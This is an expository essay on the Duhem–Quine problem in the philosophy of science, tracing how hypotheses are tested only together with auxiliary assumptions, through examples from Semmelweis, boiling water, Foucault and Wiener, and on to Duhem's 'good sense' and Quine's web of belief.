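# The Duhem–Quine Problem: Why a Scientific Hypothesis Is Tested Only Together with Auxiliary Assumptions and Models

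## Why a hypothesis predicts nothing without further assumptions

The Duhem–Quine problem in the philosophy of science concerns what a failed prediction proves. To test a hypothesis, a scientist works out what should happen if it is true, then checks whether that happens. But hardly any hypothesis yields a prediction on its own. The scientist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the experimental conditions, the rest of accepted theory and the absence of disturbances. Philosophers call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses, or auxiliaries. If the prediction fails, the mistake may lie in the hypothesis or in any of the auxiliaries, and the failure alone does not show which.

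Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, historian and philosopher of science, stated the problem for experiments in physics at the start of the twentieth century. W. V. O. Quine, an American logician, extended it in the 1950s to all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science who has written on physics and economics, adds an account of the models that connect general laws to particular predictions, and of what makes a fact evidence for a claim.

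Philosophers also discuss the problem under the name "underdetermination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two kinds. Holist underdetermination is the difficulty just described, that a failed prediction does not show which member of the tested group to give up. Contrastive underdetermination is the possibility that the same evidence supports two or more rival theories. For example, someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

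### The logic of a failed prediction

The simplest picture of a test has no auxiliaries in it. Hempel, in *Scientific Inquiry*, illustrates it with Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician who tried in the 1840s to find out why so many women in one maternity division of the Vienna General Hospital died of childbed fever. In 1846 the death rate there was 11.4 percent, against 2.7 percent in the division next door. One conjecture blamed terror. A priest on his way to dying patients used to walk through the wards behind an attendant ringing a bell, and the sight supposedly weakened the women. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route, without the bell. Deaths did not fall, and Semmelweis dropped the conjecture. His reasoning had this form:

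- If H is true, then O will happen.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore H is false.

Logicians call this *modus tollens*, and it is valid: if both premises are true, the conclusion has to be true as well.

A successful prediction does not guarantee that a hypothesis is true. Semmelweis conjectured that doctors were carrying matter from corpses into the wards on their hands. He predicted that washing in chlorinated lime would reduce deaths, and in 1848 the death rate fell to 1.27 percent. Yet the first form of his hypothesis, that corpses were essentially the only source of the disease, was false. He later found that putrid matter from a living patient could also cause it. No number of successes can prove a hypothesis, and one clear failure cannot disprove it either, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions.

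The trouble is with the first premise. "If H is true, then O will happen" is rarely true as it stands. Even the test with the priest took for granted that the women, no longer seeing or hearing the procession, were no longer afraid of it. If they knew perfectly well that the priest was still coming and going, rerouting him tested very little. Written out honestly, the premise is

H & A₁ & A₂ & … & Aₙ ⊨ O

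where H is the hypothesis under test, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliaries and O is the predicted observation. The sign ⊨ means "entails": there is no possible case in which everything to its left is true and O is false. Now suppose O fails. *Modus tollens* still applies, but it applies to the whole left-hand side. What follows is that the conjunction is false, and a conjunction is false as soon as one of its members is. So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, and nothing more specific follows. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, accepted the point. Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered* (2013) quotes his admission that "by this mode of inference we falsify the whole system".

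A hypothesis H and its n auxiliaries are n + 1 statements, each of which can be true or false, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible combinations. A failed prediction rules out only the one in which all the statements are true. With three auxiliaries, 15 of the 16 combinations remain, and H is true in 7 of them and false in 8. With ten auxiliaries, 2,047 of the 2,048 combinations remain, and H is true in 1,023 of them.

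The count assumes that the statements are logically independent, so that every combination is possible. It also weights all the combinations equally, so a case in which the law, the thermometer and the barometer are all wrong counts as much as a case in which somebody misread a dial. "7 out of 15" is therefore not the probability that H is true, and a scientist may have excellent reasons for thinking that nearly all the surviving combinations are far-fetched.

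Cuonzo (2006), in *A Paradox Concerning Science and Knowledge*, shows that ignoring this leads to absurdity. If no one can test a hypothesis apart from an indefinite set of auxiliaries, and showing that a hypothesis is mistaken requires separating it from its auxiliaries, then no one can show any hypothesis to be mistaken. This would include the hypothesis that the Earth is a cube, since a defender could explain the Earth's round shadow during an eclipse by claiming that light rounds off the shadows of cubes. The cube hypothesis is plainly mistaken, so something in the argument must be wrong, and the second premise looks weakest. Someone with good separate grounds for trusting the auxiliaries has good grounds for blaming H when a prediction fails, although the failure does not deductively prove H false. How those grounds work is an open question, which Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in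 *Duhem's problem revisited*, frame in terms of confirmation. They ask how the standing of H and the standing of A are each affected when the two together entail that something will not happen, and it happens.

### Water that boils at 97 °C

Suppose someone heats a pan of water to check the schoolroom fact that water boils at 100 °C. The water boils and the thermometer reads 97 °C. Laid out in the schema, the test looks like this:

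- H: pure water boils at 100 °C under normal atmospheric pressure.
- A₁: the water in the pan is pure.
- A₂: the air pressure in the kitchen is normal.
- A₃: the thermometer reads correctly.
- O: the thermometer in the boiling water reads 100 °C.

O is false, so at least one of the other four statements is false, and 15 combinations remain.

Most people would rightly suspect the pressure first. According to Snyder's tables for kitchen staff in *Calibrating Thermometers in Boiling Water*, water boils at 206.6 °F (97.0 °C) at 3,000 feet (about 914 metres) above sea level. A kitchen at that height would explain the whole discrepancy without changing any other assumption. Bad weather is a much less likely explanation, because at sea level a fall in barometric pressure from 29.92 to 29.0 inches of mercury lowers the boiling point by only 1.53 °F, less than 1 °C.

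If the kitchen is by the sea, the next thing to suspect is the thermometer. Snyder reports that a cheap dial thermometer, after its owner has reset it in slush ice, can easily be off by 4.4 °F (about 2.4 °C) at 150 °F. An error of that size would account for most of the missing three degrees. Impure water is a less obvious explanation, because dissolved salt raises the boiling point and would make a reading of 97 °C harder to explain. The contaminant would have to be something like alcohol, which boils more readily than water.

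H itself is also open to question. Hasok Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, argues that the fact taught in school is strictly false. In the 1810s the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100 °C in a metal vessel but at 101.2 °C in a glass one. Chang repeated such experiments in a London chemistry laboratory and easily found differences of up to 3 °C between vessels. Removing the dissolved air from water can raise its boiling temperature by about ten degrees. One could conclude either that H is false or that it is true given two more auxiliaries nobody had thought to write down, that the vessel is of the ordinary sort and that the water holds its usual air. The choice depends partly on how H was originally worded.

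These effects mostly raise the temperature, so they do little to explain a reading of 97 °C. The reading is easier to explain if another unstated assumption was false, namely that the water was fully boiling. The eighteenth-century physicist Jean-André De Luc found that the stages from the first "hissing" to a full boil range from about 95 to 100 °C, according to a companion page to Chang's at the University of Cambridge. A cook who reads the thermometer at the first lively bubbles can therefore get 97 °C at sea level, even with a perfect instrument. Adding assumptions about the vessel, the air in the water and the full boil to the original three auxiliaries makes six. The hypothesis and these six auxiliaries can be true or false in 128 combinations, and the reading rules out only the one in which all seven are true.

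An auxiliary assumption can also depend on the hypothesis being tested. Instrument makers traditionally fixed the 100-degree mark on a thermometer with boiling water, so A₃ depends on something close to H. As Chang points out, the investigators who showed that water does not always boil at 100 °C used thermometers whose makers had assumed that it does. Even so, the mark could be made steady enough to use. A committee of the Royal Society of London, appointed in 1776, recommended holding the thermometer in the steam rather than in the water, because the temperature of the steam hardly varied with the manner of boiling. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* describes this and the other precautions, such as metal vessels.

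### The kinds of auxiliary

The kitchen example relies on several kinds of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists check in different ways.

Initial conditions describe the particular system at the start of the test. Earman and Salmon, in a textbook chapter on confirmation, use the example of Boyle's law, which holds that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant if the temperature does. No observable number follows from the law alone. But if a gas fills one cubic foot at one atmosphere, and someone raises the pressure to two atmospheres while the temperature stays the same, it follows that the gas will shrink to half a cubic foot. Earman and Salmon list initial conditions separately from auxiliary hypotheses, but this makes no difference when deciding what to blame for a failed prediction, because an error in the starting volume can cause the failure just as an error in the law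 can.

Background theory is whatever the tester borrows from established knowledge. Michigan Tech's *Testing hypotheses (cont.)* explains that Semmelweis's prediction about hand-washing depended both on the claim that infectious matter caused childbed fever and on the claim that chlorinated lime destroys infectious matter. If the lime had not worked, the deaths would have continued, and a correct hypothesis about their cause would have seemed false.

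The theory of the instrument connects a reading to the quantity it is supposed to measure. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book of that name, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0 and 100 °C, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Anyone who reads a temperature off one of them is assuming something about how its liquid expands. A more mundane assumption is that the mercury in the stem is at the same temperature as the mercury in the bulb, which the slides note may not be true.

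Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, thinks that some hypotheses can be tested without auxiliary assumptions. His example is Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If astronomers record many positions of a planet and these do not lie on such an ellipse, then, for Gillies, they have falsified the law without using auxiliaries. The law does give the shape of the orbit without any theory of forces. But astronomers observe only a planet's direction in the sky, from a moving Earth and through air that bends light, and they need assumptions about the Earth's motion and the bending of light to work out the orbit. If these count as auxiliaries, then testing Kepler's law also requires auxiliaries, though relatively safe ones.

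Another kind of auxiliary is the assumption that nothing else interferes. Gillies contrasts Kepler with Newton, whose three laws of motion and law of gravity yield no planetary orbit until someone adds, among other things, that no force except gravity acts on the planets. Such an assumption is harder to check than a thermometer, because nobody can list everything that might interfere.

Testing a hypothesis about chances requires statistical assumptions. In Earman and Salmon's example, if large doses of vitamin C shorten colds, patients who take them will probably recover sooner on average than the control group, but this is not certain. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, therefore restates the problem for predictions that are only probable. In his example, H is that a patient does not have tuberculosis, and A gives the error rates of the test kit.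 Together they make a negative result 99.8 percent probable. A positive result casts doubt on at least one of them, but both may still be true, because two in a thousand people without tuberculosis test positive. The failed prediction therefore does not rule out the conjunction of H and A, as it would if they had logically entailed a negative result.

The last kind is a model of the system, a simplified description that lets the tester calculate. Liu and Adams (2018), in *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem*, threw straws to study an old puzzle about chance. If a straw lands at random across a circle, how likely is the part inside the circle to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn in it? The physicist E. T. Jaynes's answer of one half holds only for an infinitely long straw. For real straws, the probability depends on the ratio of the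 circle's diameter to the straw's length. By Liu and Adams's formula, which counts only straws that cross the circle's edge twice, it drops to about 0.10 when the diameter equals the length. Both calculations make the same assumption about randomness, so the results differ only because the model changed.

Liu and Adams photographed 3,600 throws and drew circles of different sizes over the pictures. The results fitted the formula well when the straw was long compared with the circle. As the circle's diameter approached the straw's length, the results deviated from the formula, and more data would not have removed the deviation. The analysis also discards the most throws in those cases. Liu and Adams think the limited size of their photographs is the most likely cause of the deviation, but they leave this for further investigation.

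## Duhem's argument about experiments in physics

Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) came to the problem as a working physicist. In his main project, "energetics", he tried to derive all of physics and chemistry from a generalised thermodynamics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*. Philosophers now remember him for confirmational holism, the view that hypotheses can be tested against evidence only in groups. He had earlier thought that physicists could draw their hypotheses from observation by induction. Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, traces his change of mind to an optical experiment that Otto Wiener published in 1890.

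Duhem made the argument most fully in a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906, second edition 1914). Sandra Harding reprinted the chapter in English as *Physical Theory and Experiment* in a 1976 anthology.

### Why physicists need theory in the laboratory

Duhem begins with physiology, where he thinks testing is logically simple. The physiologist Claude Bernard had taught that experimenters should put their theories aside while they observe. Duhem imagines a physiologist who believes that the anterior roots of a spinal nerve control movement and the posterior roots carry sensation. The physiologist cuts an anterior root and expects part of the body to lose movement but keep feeling. He must report every twitch, including those he did not expect. He may attribute a twitch to a secondary cause only if a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. This takes honesty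 and detachment, but he can watch the animal without relying on his theory of the nerves.

A physicist needs theory even to read a dial. Duhem describes physicists as working with two sets of apparatus at once, a real one of glass and metal and an idealised one that they reason about. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, gives the example of measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The physicist sees a needle move, not the resistance itself, and needs a theory of electric currents to infer the resistance from that movement.

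Duhem admits that chemists and physiologists also use thermometers and galvanometers, but says that they are trusting physicists' theories, while physicists have to trust their own. He also concedes that this difference matters little to logic, which weakens his contrast between the sciences. The important distinction seems to be between experiments that rely on theory and those that don't, and both kinds occur within each science. Gillies thinks Duhem was right to limit his thesis but wrong to limit it to physics. In his view, experiment can falsify Snell's law of refraction for glass in isolation, while physiology no doubt contains hypotheses that nobody can test alone. Even the nerve experiment assumes that the surgeon cut the right root and damaged nothing else.

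Duhem's argument starts from a claim about how physicists work. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, and to establish whether the predicted effect occurred, they have to use many other theories. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis and these theories as a group, so physicists can never test one hypothesis in isolation. On Ariew's reading, Duhem took it to be an empirical finding about physics that no theoretical hypothesis has observable consequences by itself, and inferred from this the separate claim that observation alone can never conclusively falsify one. If someone produced a hypothesis of physics that did have observable consequences by itself, Duhem could weaken "no hypotheses" to "few" and keep the rest of his view.

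The philosopher Philip Quinn objected to that inference, arguing that if physicists could prove the auxiliaries true, a failed prediction would refute the hypothesis. Nancy Tuana replied that if they could conclusively verify any theoretical hypothesis, the claim that hypotheses cannot be tested separately would already be false. Quinn withdrew the objection, and Ariew thinks Tuana was right.

Duhem compares the physicist with a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect a patient to make a diagnosis. The doctor has to infer where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body.

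### The speed of light in air and water

Duhem's best-known case concerns the emission theory of light, which Isaac Newton proposed and Pierre-Simon Laplace and Jean-Baptiste Biot later defended. On this theory light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles, which nearby matter attracts or repels. When a projectile reaches the surface of water, the water pulls it straight in. The pull increases the part of its speed directed into the water and leaves the part along the surface unchanged. Call the speed of light *a* in air and *w* in water, and let *i* and *r* be the angles that the ray makes with the perpendicular in air and in water. Then:

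a sin i = w sin r, so sin i / sin r = w / a

The ratio sin i / sin r is the refractive index, which for water is about 4/3. Light should therefore travel about a third faster in water than in air. In the rival theory of Christiaan Huygens, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel, light is a wave in an all-pervading medium, the ether. A wave bends towards the perpendicular when it slows down, so the ratio is a / w. Light should then travel in water at about three quarters of its speed in air.

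François Arago proposed comparing the speeds of light in air and water, but his procedure did not work in practice. Léon Foucault modified it and made the comparison in 1850. He used a rotating mirror, which turned slightly while the light was travelling, so a longer delay moved the returning spot further. Light that had passed through air made a colourless spot, and light that had passed through water made a greenish one. If light were faster in water, the greenish spot would have appeared to the left of the colourless one. It appeared to the right, so light was slower in water.

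Arago had expected such a result to prove that light is a wave. Duhem replies that Foucault refuted Newton's whole system of optics, which combined the idea that light consists of projectiles with assumptions about the forces between light and matter. A defender could keep the projectiles and change the assumptions about forces. Duhem is sure that physicists would have found an emission theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the effort.

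Duhem does not supply one, and the repair is harder than he suggests. To bend by the observed amount and still travel at three quarters of its former speed, a projectile would have to lose seven sixteenths of the component of its velocity parallel to the surface, whatever its angle of arrival. A pull straight into the water cannot do that. Something like friction could, but it would have to stop once the projectile was inside, or the light would keep slowing down. Such a theory is not self-contradictory, which is enough for Duhem's logical point, but few physicists would have wanted to defend it.

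### Wiener's missing bands

Wiener's experiment is a better case for Duhem, because someone worked out the alternative. It concerned polarised light, which vibrates in a single direction at right angles to the ray. Physicists could identify a "plane of polarisation" for such light, but Fresnel held that the vibrations were perpendicular to this plane, while Franz Neumann and James MacCullagh held that they were parallel to it.

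Wiener tried to settle the question with standing waves, the fixed pattern of strong and weak vibration that forms where a wave overlaps with its own reflection. Heinrich Hertz had recently detected electromagnetic waves about eight metres long. Wiener did a similar experiment with light, whose waves are about ten million times shorter (encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Otto*). He recorded the pattern on a gelatine-coated photographic plate.

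In the version Duhem describes, a beam strikes a sheet of glass at 45°, so the reflected beam leaves at right angles to the incoming one. The plane of polarisation is perpendicular to the plane that contains the two beams. If Neumann was right, both beams vibrate in the same direction, perpendicular to the plane that contains them. They should cancel in some places and reinforce each other in others, producing dark and light bands. If Fresnel was right, the two beams vibrate at right angles to each other and cannot cancel, so there should be no bands. Wiener found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

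Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that light consists of simple periodic vibrations, that the darkening of the plate indicates the intensity of the light, and that this intensity depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. The mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by giving up the last assumption and supposing that the intensity depends on the potential energy instead. A vibrating medium has kinetic energy because it moves and potential energy because the vibration deforms it.

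A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose that the two beams are equally strong and vibrate in the same direction, as Neumann's hypothesis implies. Let *z* be the distance from the glass and *x* the distance along it. Apart from a possible shift in the position of the pattern, the displacement of the medium at time *t* is

u = 2A cos(kz) cos(kx − ωt)

where A is the amplitude of each beam, ω gives the rate of vibration, and *k* depends on the wavelength and is the same in both directions because the angle is 45°. The average kinetic energy is proportional to cos²(kz), which rises and falls with distance from the glass and would produce bands. The potential energy depends on how steeply the displacement changes in the *x* and *z* directions. Its average is proportional to cos²(kz) + sin²(kz), which is 1 everywhere. So if the plate responds to potential energy, Neumann's hypothesis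 also implies that there will be no bands.

Poincaré also questioned the assumption that when light meets a reflecting surface head-on, the surface is always a node, a place where the vibration vanishes. His dispute with Alfred Cornu and Alfred Potier had come down to this question. In an 1891 note, *Sur la réflexion métallique*, he wrote that he still doubted whether Wiener's experiment was decisive. He pointed out that the surface of glass is a node in Fresnel's theory but a place of maximum vibration in Neumann's.

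In the later electromagnetic theory of light, the electric field is perpendicular to the plane of polarisation, as Fresnel's vibrations were, and the magnetic field is parallel to it, as Neumann's were. On this theory, Wiener's result shows that the electric field, rather than the magnetic field, darkens a photographic plate.

### Why no experiment is crucial

Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher, compared a decisive experiment to a signpost at a crossroads. If only two hypotheses could explain something, and an experiment refuted one of them, the other would have to be true. Duhem thinks no experiment in physics can establish a hypothesis this way, for two reasons.

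Duhem argued that an experiment refutes a group of hypotheses together. Foucault's result counted against Newton's optics as a whole and did not show which part was wrong.

The other reason is that refuting one hypothesis establishes its rival only if there is no third possibility, and this would hold even if every auxiliary were certain. In geometry, if one of two contradictory propositions is false, the other must be true. But "light consists of projectiles" and "light is a wave in the ether" could both be false. Duhem points out that James Clerk Maxwell had already described light as an electrical disturbance in a dielectric (an insulating medium). Maxwell's light is still a wave, but quantum physics has since provided a stronger example. Light exchanges energy in separate packets yet produces interference patterns, which fits neither Newton's projectile theory nor Huygens's wave theory.

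Gillies suggests a weaker definition, on which an experiment is crucial if two theories predict opposite results, so that one of them must be rejected. This definition does not require the surviving theory to be true, so unknown rivals are not a problem. Auxiliary assumptions remain a problem, because defenders of a theory that relies on them can attribute its failed prediction to them.

Duhem argues that physicists cannot avoid the difficulty by establishing their hypotheses one at a time, directly from observation. Newton claimed to have derived his law of gravity in this way from Kepler's laws, but Duhem replies that the law of gravity contradicts them. If all bodies attract one another, the planets disturb each other's orbits, and those orbits are not exact ellipses. Newton therefore cannot simply have generalised from Kepler's laws. Those laws fit the observations only approximately,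 and infinitely many other laws fit the same observations equally well.

André-Marie Ampère likewise said he had deduced his theory of electric currents only from experience. At the end of his treatise, he admitted that he had not yet had time to build some of the instruments, including one for the experiment that was supposed to establish how the force between currents varies with distance.

### Good sense

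Physicists still decide what to blame. Duhem considers a falling body whose acceleration varies slightly, although a law of physics says that a freely falling body accelerates uniformly. A physicist could reject the law or say that air resistance kept the body from falling freely. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy thought that no experiment could contradict the law, because it defines what "falling freely" means. Duhem agrees that physicists will blame the air, but he thinks they will do so because rejecting the law would destroy a large and successful theory, and because corrections for air resistance have often worked before.

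Those reasons can stop applying. For thousands of years people took for granted that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium, and carpenters and surveyors used light to check that things were straight. Physicists at first attributed the diffraction effects that Francesco Grimaldi had observed to some source of error. Eventually they gave up the principle instead, and optics made rapid progress.

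Duhem says that "good sense" (*le bon sens*) guides such choices. He imagines one physicist who protects a theory's basic assumptions by adding corrections, and another who replaces one of the assumptions. Neither is being illogical, but other people may reasonably think the first stubborn for defending a failing theory, or the second hasty. Such judgements are vague, and different people reach them at different times, so disputes can last for years. Biot went on repairing the emission theory while Fresnel produced new experiments in favour of the wave theory. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. Duhem says that logic did not compel him to, but that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense. He adds that vanity and partisanship delay these decisions, and that a physicist needs to be an impartial judge.

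Philosophers disagree about whether good sense justifies a choice of theory or only describes how people make it. Ivanova (2010), in *Pierre Duhem's Good Sense as a guide to Theory Choice*, treats it as an attempt to show that scientists can choose rationally without following rules. Her main difficulty with it is how to tell who has good sense, since both sides in a dispute will claim it. If later evidence decides between them, the evidence justifies the choice and good sense is redundant. Ivanova and Paternotte (2012) restate this difficulty in *Theory Choice, Good Sense and Social Consensus*. They also show that good sense is not entirely accurate as a description. Duhem says that indecision does not last forever, but they point out that physicists still have several rival interpretations of quantum mechanics.

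David Stump proposes that the justification lies in the scientist's character, much as people trust a verdict because the judge was fair. But fair-minded people can disagree, and they can all be wrong. In *Is there a place for epistemic virtues in theory choice?*, Ivanova argues that neither the virtues of theories, such as simplicity, nor those of scientists single out one choice. Fairweather, in *The epistemic value of good sense*, defends a compromise between Stump's reading and Ivanova's.

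Ivanova and Paternotte suggest that impartiality matters because of its effect on the scientific community. Scientists' personal biases differ, so setting them aside brings opinions closer and helps the community agree sooner. This explains why good sense might speed up science, as Duhem thought it would. Ivanova and Paternotte acknowledge that it does not show that scientists will agree on the right theory. They also discuss work suggesting that science benefits when some people stubbornly pursue unpopular ideas.

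Shaw (2021), in *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit*, thinks that these readings mistake the role of good sense. In Shaw's view, scientists use it to decide when to stop working on a theory, not which theory to accept. Shaw's reading fits Duhem's text well, since the section on good sense is about hypotheses that ought to be abandoned, and Duhem had just argued that abandoning one theory does not prove its rival. It also makes Biot's decision easier to understand. Defenders of the emission theory had struggled to explain interference, diffraction and polarisation since Young's experiments at the start of the century, and Foucault's result added to their difficulties.

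In both of Duhem's examples, we can identify the reasons for the choice. Physicists blamed the air because correcting for it had worked well before and the alternative was to give up a successful theory. Biot gave up a theory that had faced difficulties for decades. Reasons like these justify a choice, though not conclusively. Calling them "good sense" adds little to the justification, and Duhem offers no way to tell when someone has weighed them badly.

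Duhem's own career illustrates the problem with relying on good sense. As Gillies recounts, Duhem rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's theory of relativity. He had written that even Newton's law of gravity was provisional, yet in a wartime booklet of 1915 he dismissed relativity as an aberration of the German mind. Duhem's own warnings about passion would explain the lapse, but that diagnosis is much easier to make now that relativity has succeeded. Gillies accepts that scientists need good sense, but considers it a starting point for further analysis, not a solution.

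### Duhem's thesis and the Duhem–Quine thesis

The Duhem–Quine thesis is stronger than anything Duhem argued for. Ariew divides it into two claims, that experience cannot refute a single statement in isolation and that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, by changing enough of their other beliefs. Duhem accepted a version of the first claim, limited to physics, but Ariew argues that he did not accept the second. Duhem says that the cautious physicist and the bold one may each be content if they succeed in accounting for the experiment, but he does not promise that they will succeed.

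Gillies reads Duhem slightly differently. He thinks Duhem would have agreed that logic alone allows someone to keep the particle theory of light whatever the evidence, but would have called anyone who did so unreasonable. Duhem's confidence that physicists could have reconciled the particle theory with Foucault's result supports this reading. But Duhem was discussing a single theory, and Ariew is right that he never claimed every theory could be reconciled with contrary evidence.

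Duhem and Quine also differ over how much an experiment tests. Gillies says that for Quine it tests the whole of human knowledge, whereas Duhem had a smaller group of assumptions in mind. Astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus, for example, needed many assumptions, but none about bees making honey. Duhem sometimes describes the group more broadly. He calls physics an organism in which even the most remote parts affect one another, and says that the proper test compares the entire system of physical theory with all the experimental laws. Even then, he includes only physics.

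Duhem's argument leaves out mathematics and logic, which Quine included. In the 1915 booklet, Gillies reports, Duhem argued that common sense establishes the axioms of Euclid's geometry. Palaeolithic reindeer hunters, he argued, already knew that a drawing could resemble its model perfectly at a different size, and Euclid's disputed postulate about parallel lines follows from that. He also thought that Aristotle had stated the laws of deductive logic for all time.

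## Quine's extension to all knowledge, and Grünbaum's objection

Quine removed Duhem's exemption for mathematics and logic in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), an essay about meaning that hardly mentions experiments. He did not know of Duhem's work when he wrote the essay, according to *Confirmation Holism and Underdetermination in Quine's Thought* (Severo 2012). Hempel and the philosopher Philipp Frank told him about it, and he added a footnote when the essay was reprinted. *Einstein and Duhem* (Howard 1990) points out that Albert Einstein had used a similar holist argument against empiricist theories of meaning two years before Quine's essay.

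### The two dogmas

Empiricists hold that knowledge of the world comes from experience. Mathematics and logic are hard for them to explain, because nobody checks by observation that 7 + 5 = 12. Rudolf Carnap and other logical empiricists answered that mathematical and logical statements are true because of what their words mean. Philosophers call such statements analytic, and use the term synthetic for statements whose truth depends on facts. The first dogma is the belief that analytic and synthetic statements are clearly divided.

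Quine accepts "No unmarried man is married" as a logical truth, because it stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married", as long as the logical words keep their meaning. He finds "No bachelor is married" harder to explain. It becomes a logical truth only if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", so it depends on the two expressions being synonyms, and Quine asks what makes them synonyms. A dictionary definition can't make them synonyms, because its compilers only report that people already use the expressions alike.

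Quine argues that we cannot explain "analytic" by defining synonyms as expressions that can be swapped without ever turning a true sentence into a false one. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and every creature with a kidney has a heart, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test in any language that can only describe what is actually the case, even though they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would separate them, since creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but do not necessarily have kidneys. According to Quine, however, we understand "necessarily" in this use only if we already understand "analytic".

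This circle does not show that the division is unreal, because people can often use a word reliably without being able to define it in independent terms. Quine therefore also needs his attack on the second dogma.

The second dogma is that each meaningful statement has its own set of possible experiences that would confirm it and another set that would count against it. If this were true, it would make the first dogma defensible, because an analytic statement would be one that every possible experience confirms.

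Carnap had tried in 1928 to translate statements about the physical world into statements about immediate experience, partly by assigning colours to points in space and time. In Severo's example, an observer sees red at a certain point and sees red there again a few minutes later. Carnap's rules assign red to the point for the time in between, unless other assignments count against it. The rules are meant to make the whole arrangement as simple and continuous as possible, and later experiences can change earlier assignments. If one of the observer's sensations was a hallucination, for instance, no red belongs there.

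So whether a sensation supports "this point is red" depends on what the observer believes about other points. Quine thought the rules gave a good simplified picture of science but not a translation, because they specify when to say that a colour is at a point without putting "is at" into the language of experience. He concluded that statements about the external world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body".

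Holism enters the argument here because, if a single statement has no confirming experiences of its own, it makes no sense to pick out a special class of statements that all experiences confirm. Quine goes further and calls the two dogmas "at root identical". Parrini, in *Quine on Analyticity and Holism*, disagrees, arguing that a holist can keep the analytic–synthetic distinction by making it relative, so that a statement can be analytic relative to one theory and synthetic relative to another. That seems right as far as it goes. Holism undermines one definition of "analytic", but other definitions may not depend on the idea that statements are tested against experience one at a time.

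### The web of belief

Quine replaces the two dogmas with a picture in which all our beliefs, from geography to logic, form a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. Philosophers usually call this the web of belief. When an experience conflicts with the web, we have to change some of our beliefs, but many different changes would remove the conflict.

Suppose someone believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes to look, and sees none. The obvious response is to drop the belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways to reconcile her beliefs with what she saw. She could decide that this is not Elm Street, that brick does not always look the way she thought, or that she is hallucinating. None of these is especially reasonable, but each would remove the conflict.

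Quine distinguishes the edge of the web from its centre by what people are likely to give up. "There are brick houses on Elm Street" is near the edge because certain experiences would lead almost anyone to revise it and keep nearly all their other beliefs. The laws of physics are further in. The statements of logic are near the centre because no particular experience seems to bear on them more than on other statements.

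Quine then concludes that "any statement can be held true come what may", if people change enough of their other beliefs, and that "no statement is immune to revision". The two claims are independent. Someone could think that scientists can always save Newton's laws by adjusting other beliefs, but that nothing could justify giving up arithmetic.

### Revising logic

In Duhem's schema, H and the auxiliaries together entail O. Quine treats this entailment as something people can also give up. After a failed prediction, someone could in principle keep H and every auxiliary, accept the observation, and deny that H and the auxiliaries entail O.

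Quine's example is the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement P, either P or not-P. Some people had proposed dropping it to simplify quantum mechanics, so that physicists would not have to say that a particle either has or lacks a definite position. Quine asks how this differs in principle from replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's. Gillies concedes that quantum logic has done little to resolve the puzzles of quantum mechanics, but thinks Quine was right to include logic. He points out that the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had already criticised some standard logical laws, and that researchers in artificial intelligence design non-standard logics to model particular kinds of reasoning.

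Geometry is a better example than logic because the change to geometry succeeded. In his general theory of relativity, Einstein gave up Euclid's axioms as a description of physical space.

The law of non-contradiction, that a statement and its negation are never both true, is harder to give up. *The Duhem-Popper-Quine Thesis* presents it as a counterexample to the claim that no statement is immune to revision, and prefers Popper's holism, which covered all of empirical science but not logic. One good reason to treat this law as special is that a failed prediction calls for a revision only because a prediction and its negation cannot both be true. Someone who accepted both would have no reason to change anything. This argument protects non-contradiction, or something close to it, but not every law of logic, since physicists who gave up excluded middle could still recognise a failed prediction.

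Quine wrote in 1970 that anyone who denies the law of non-contradiction is only changing the subject. Many readers have taken this as a retreat from his view that logic is open to revision, but Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine never significantly changed his mind about this.

### How people choose what to revise

Quine thought some revisions were better than others. In *Two Dogmas* he mentions two considerations for choosing among them, conservatism and simplicity. Conservatism means disturbing existing beliefs as little as possible, which is why the visitor to Elm Street changes her mind about the houses rather than her eyesight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he elsewhere adds familiarity, scope (how much a theory covers) and fecundity (how well it lends itself to further development).

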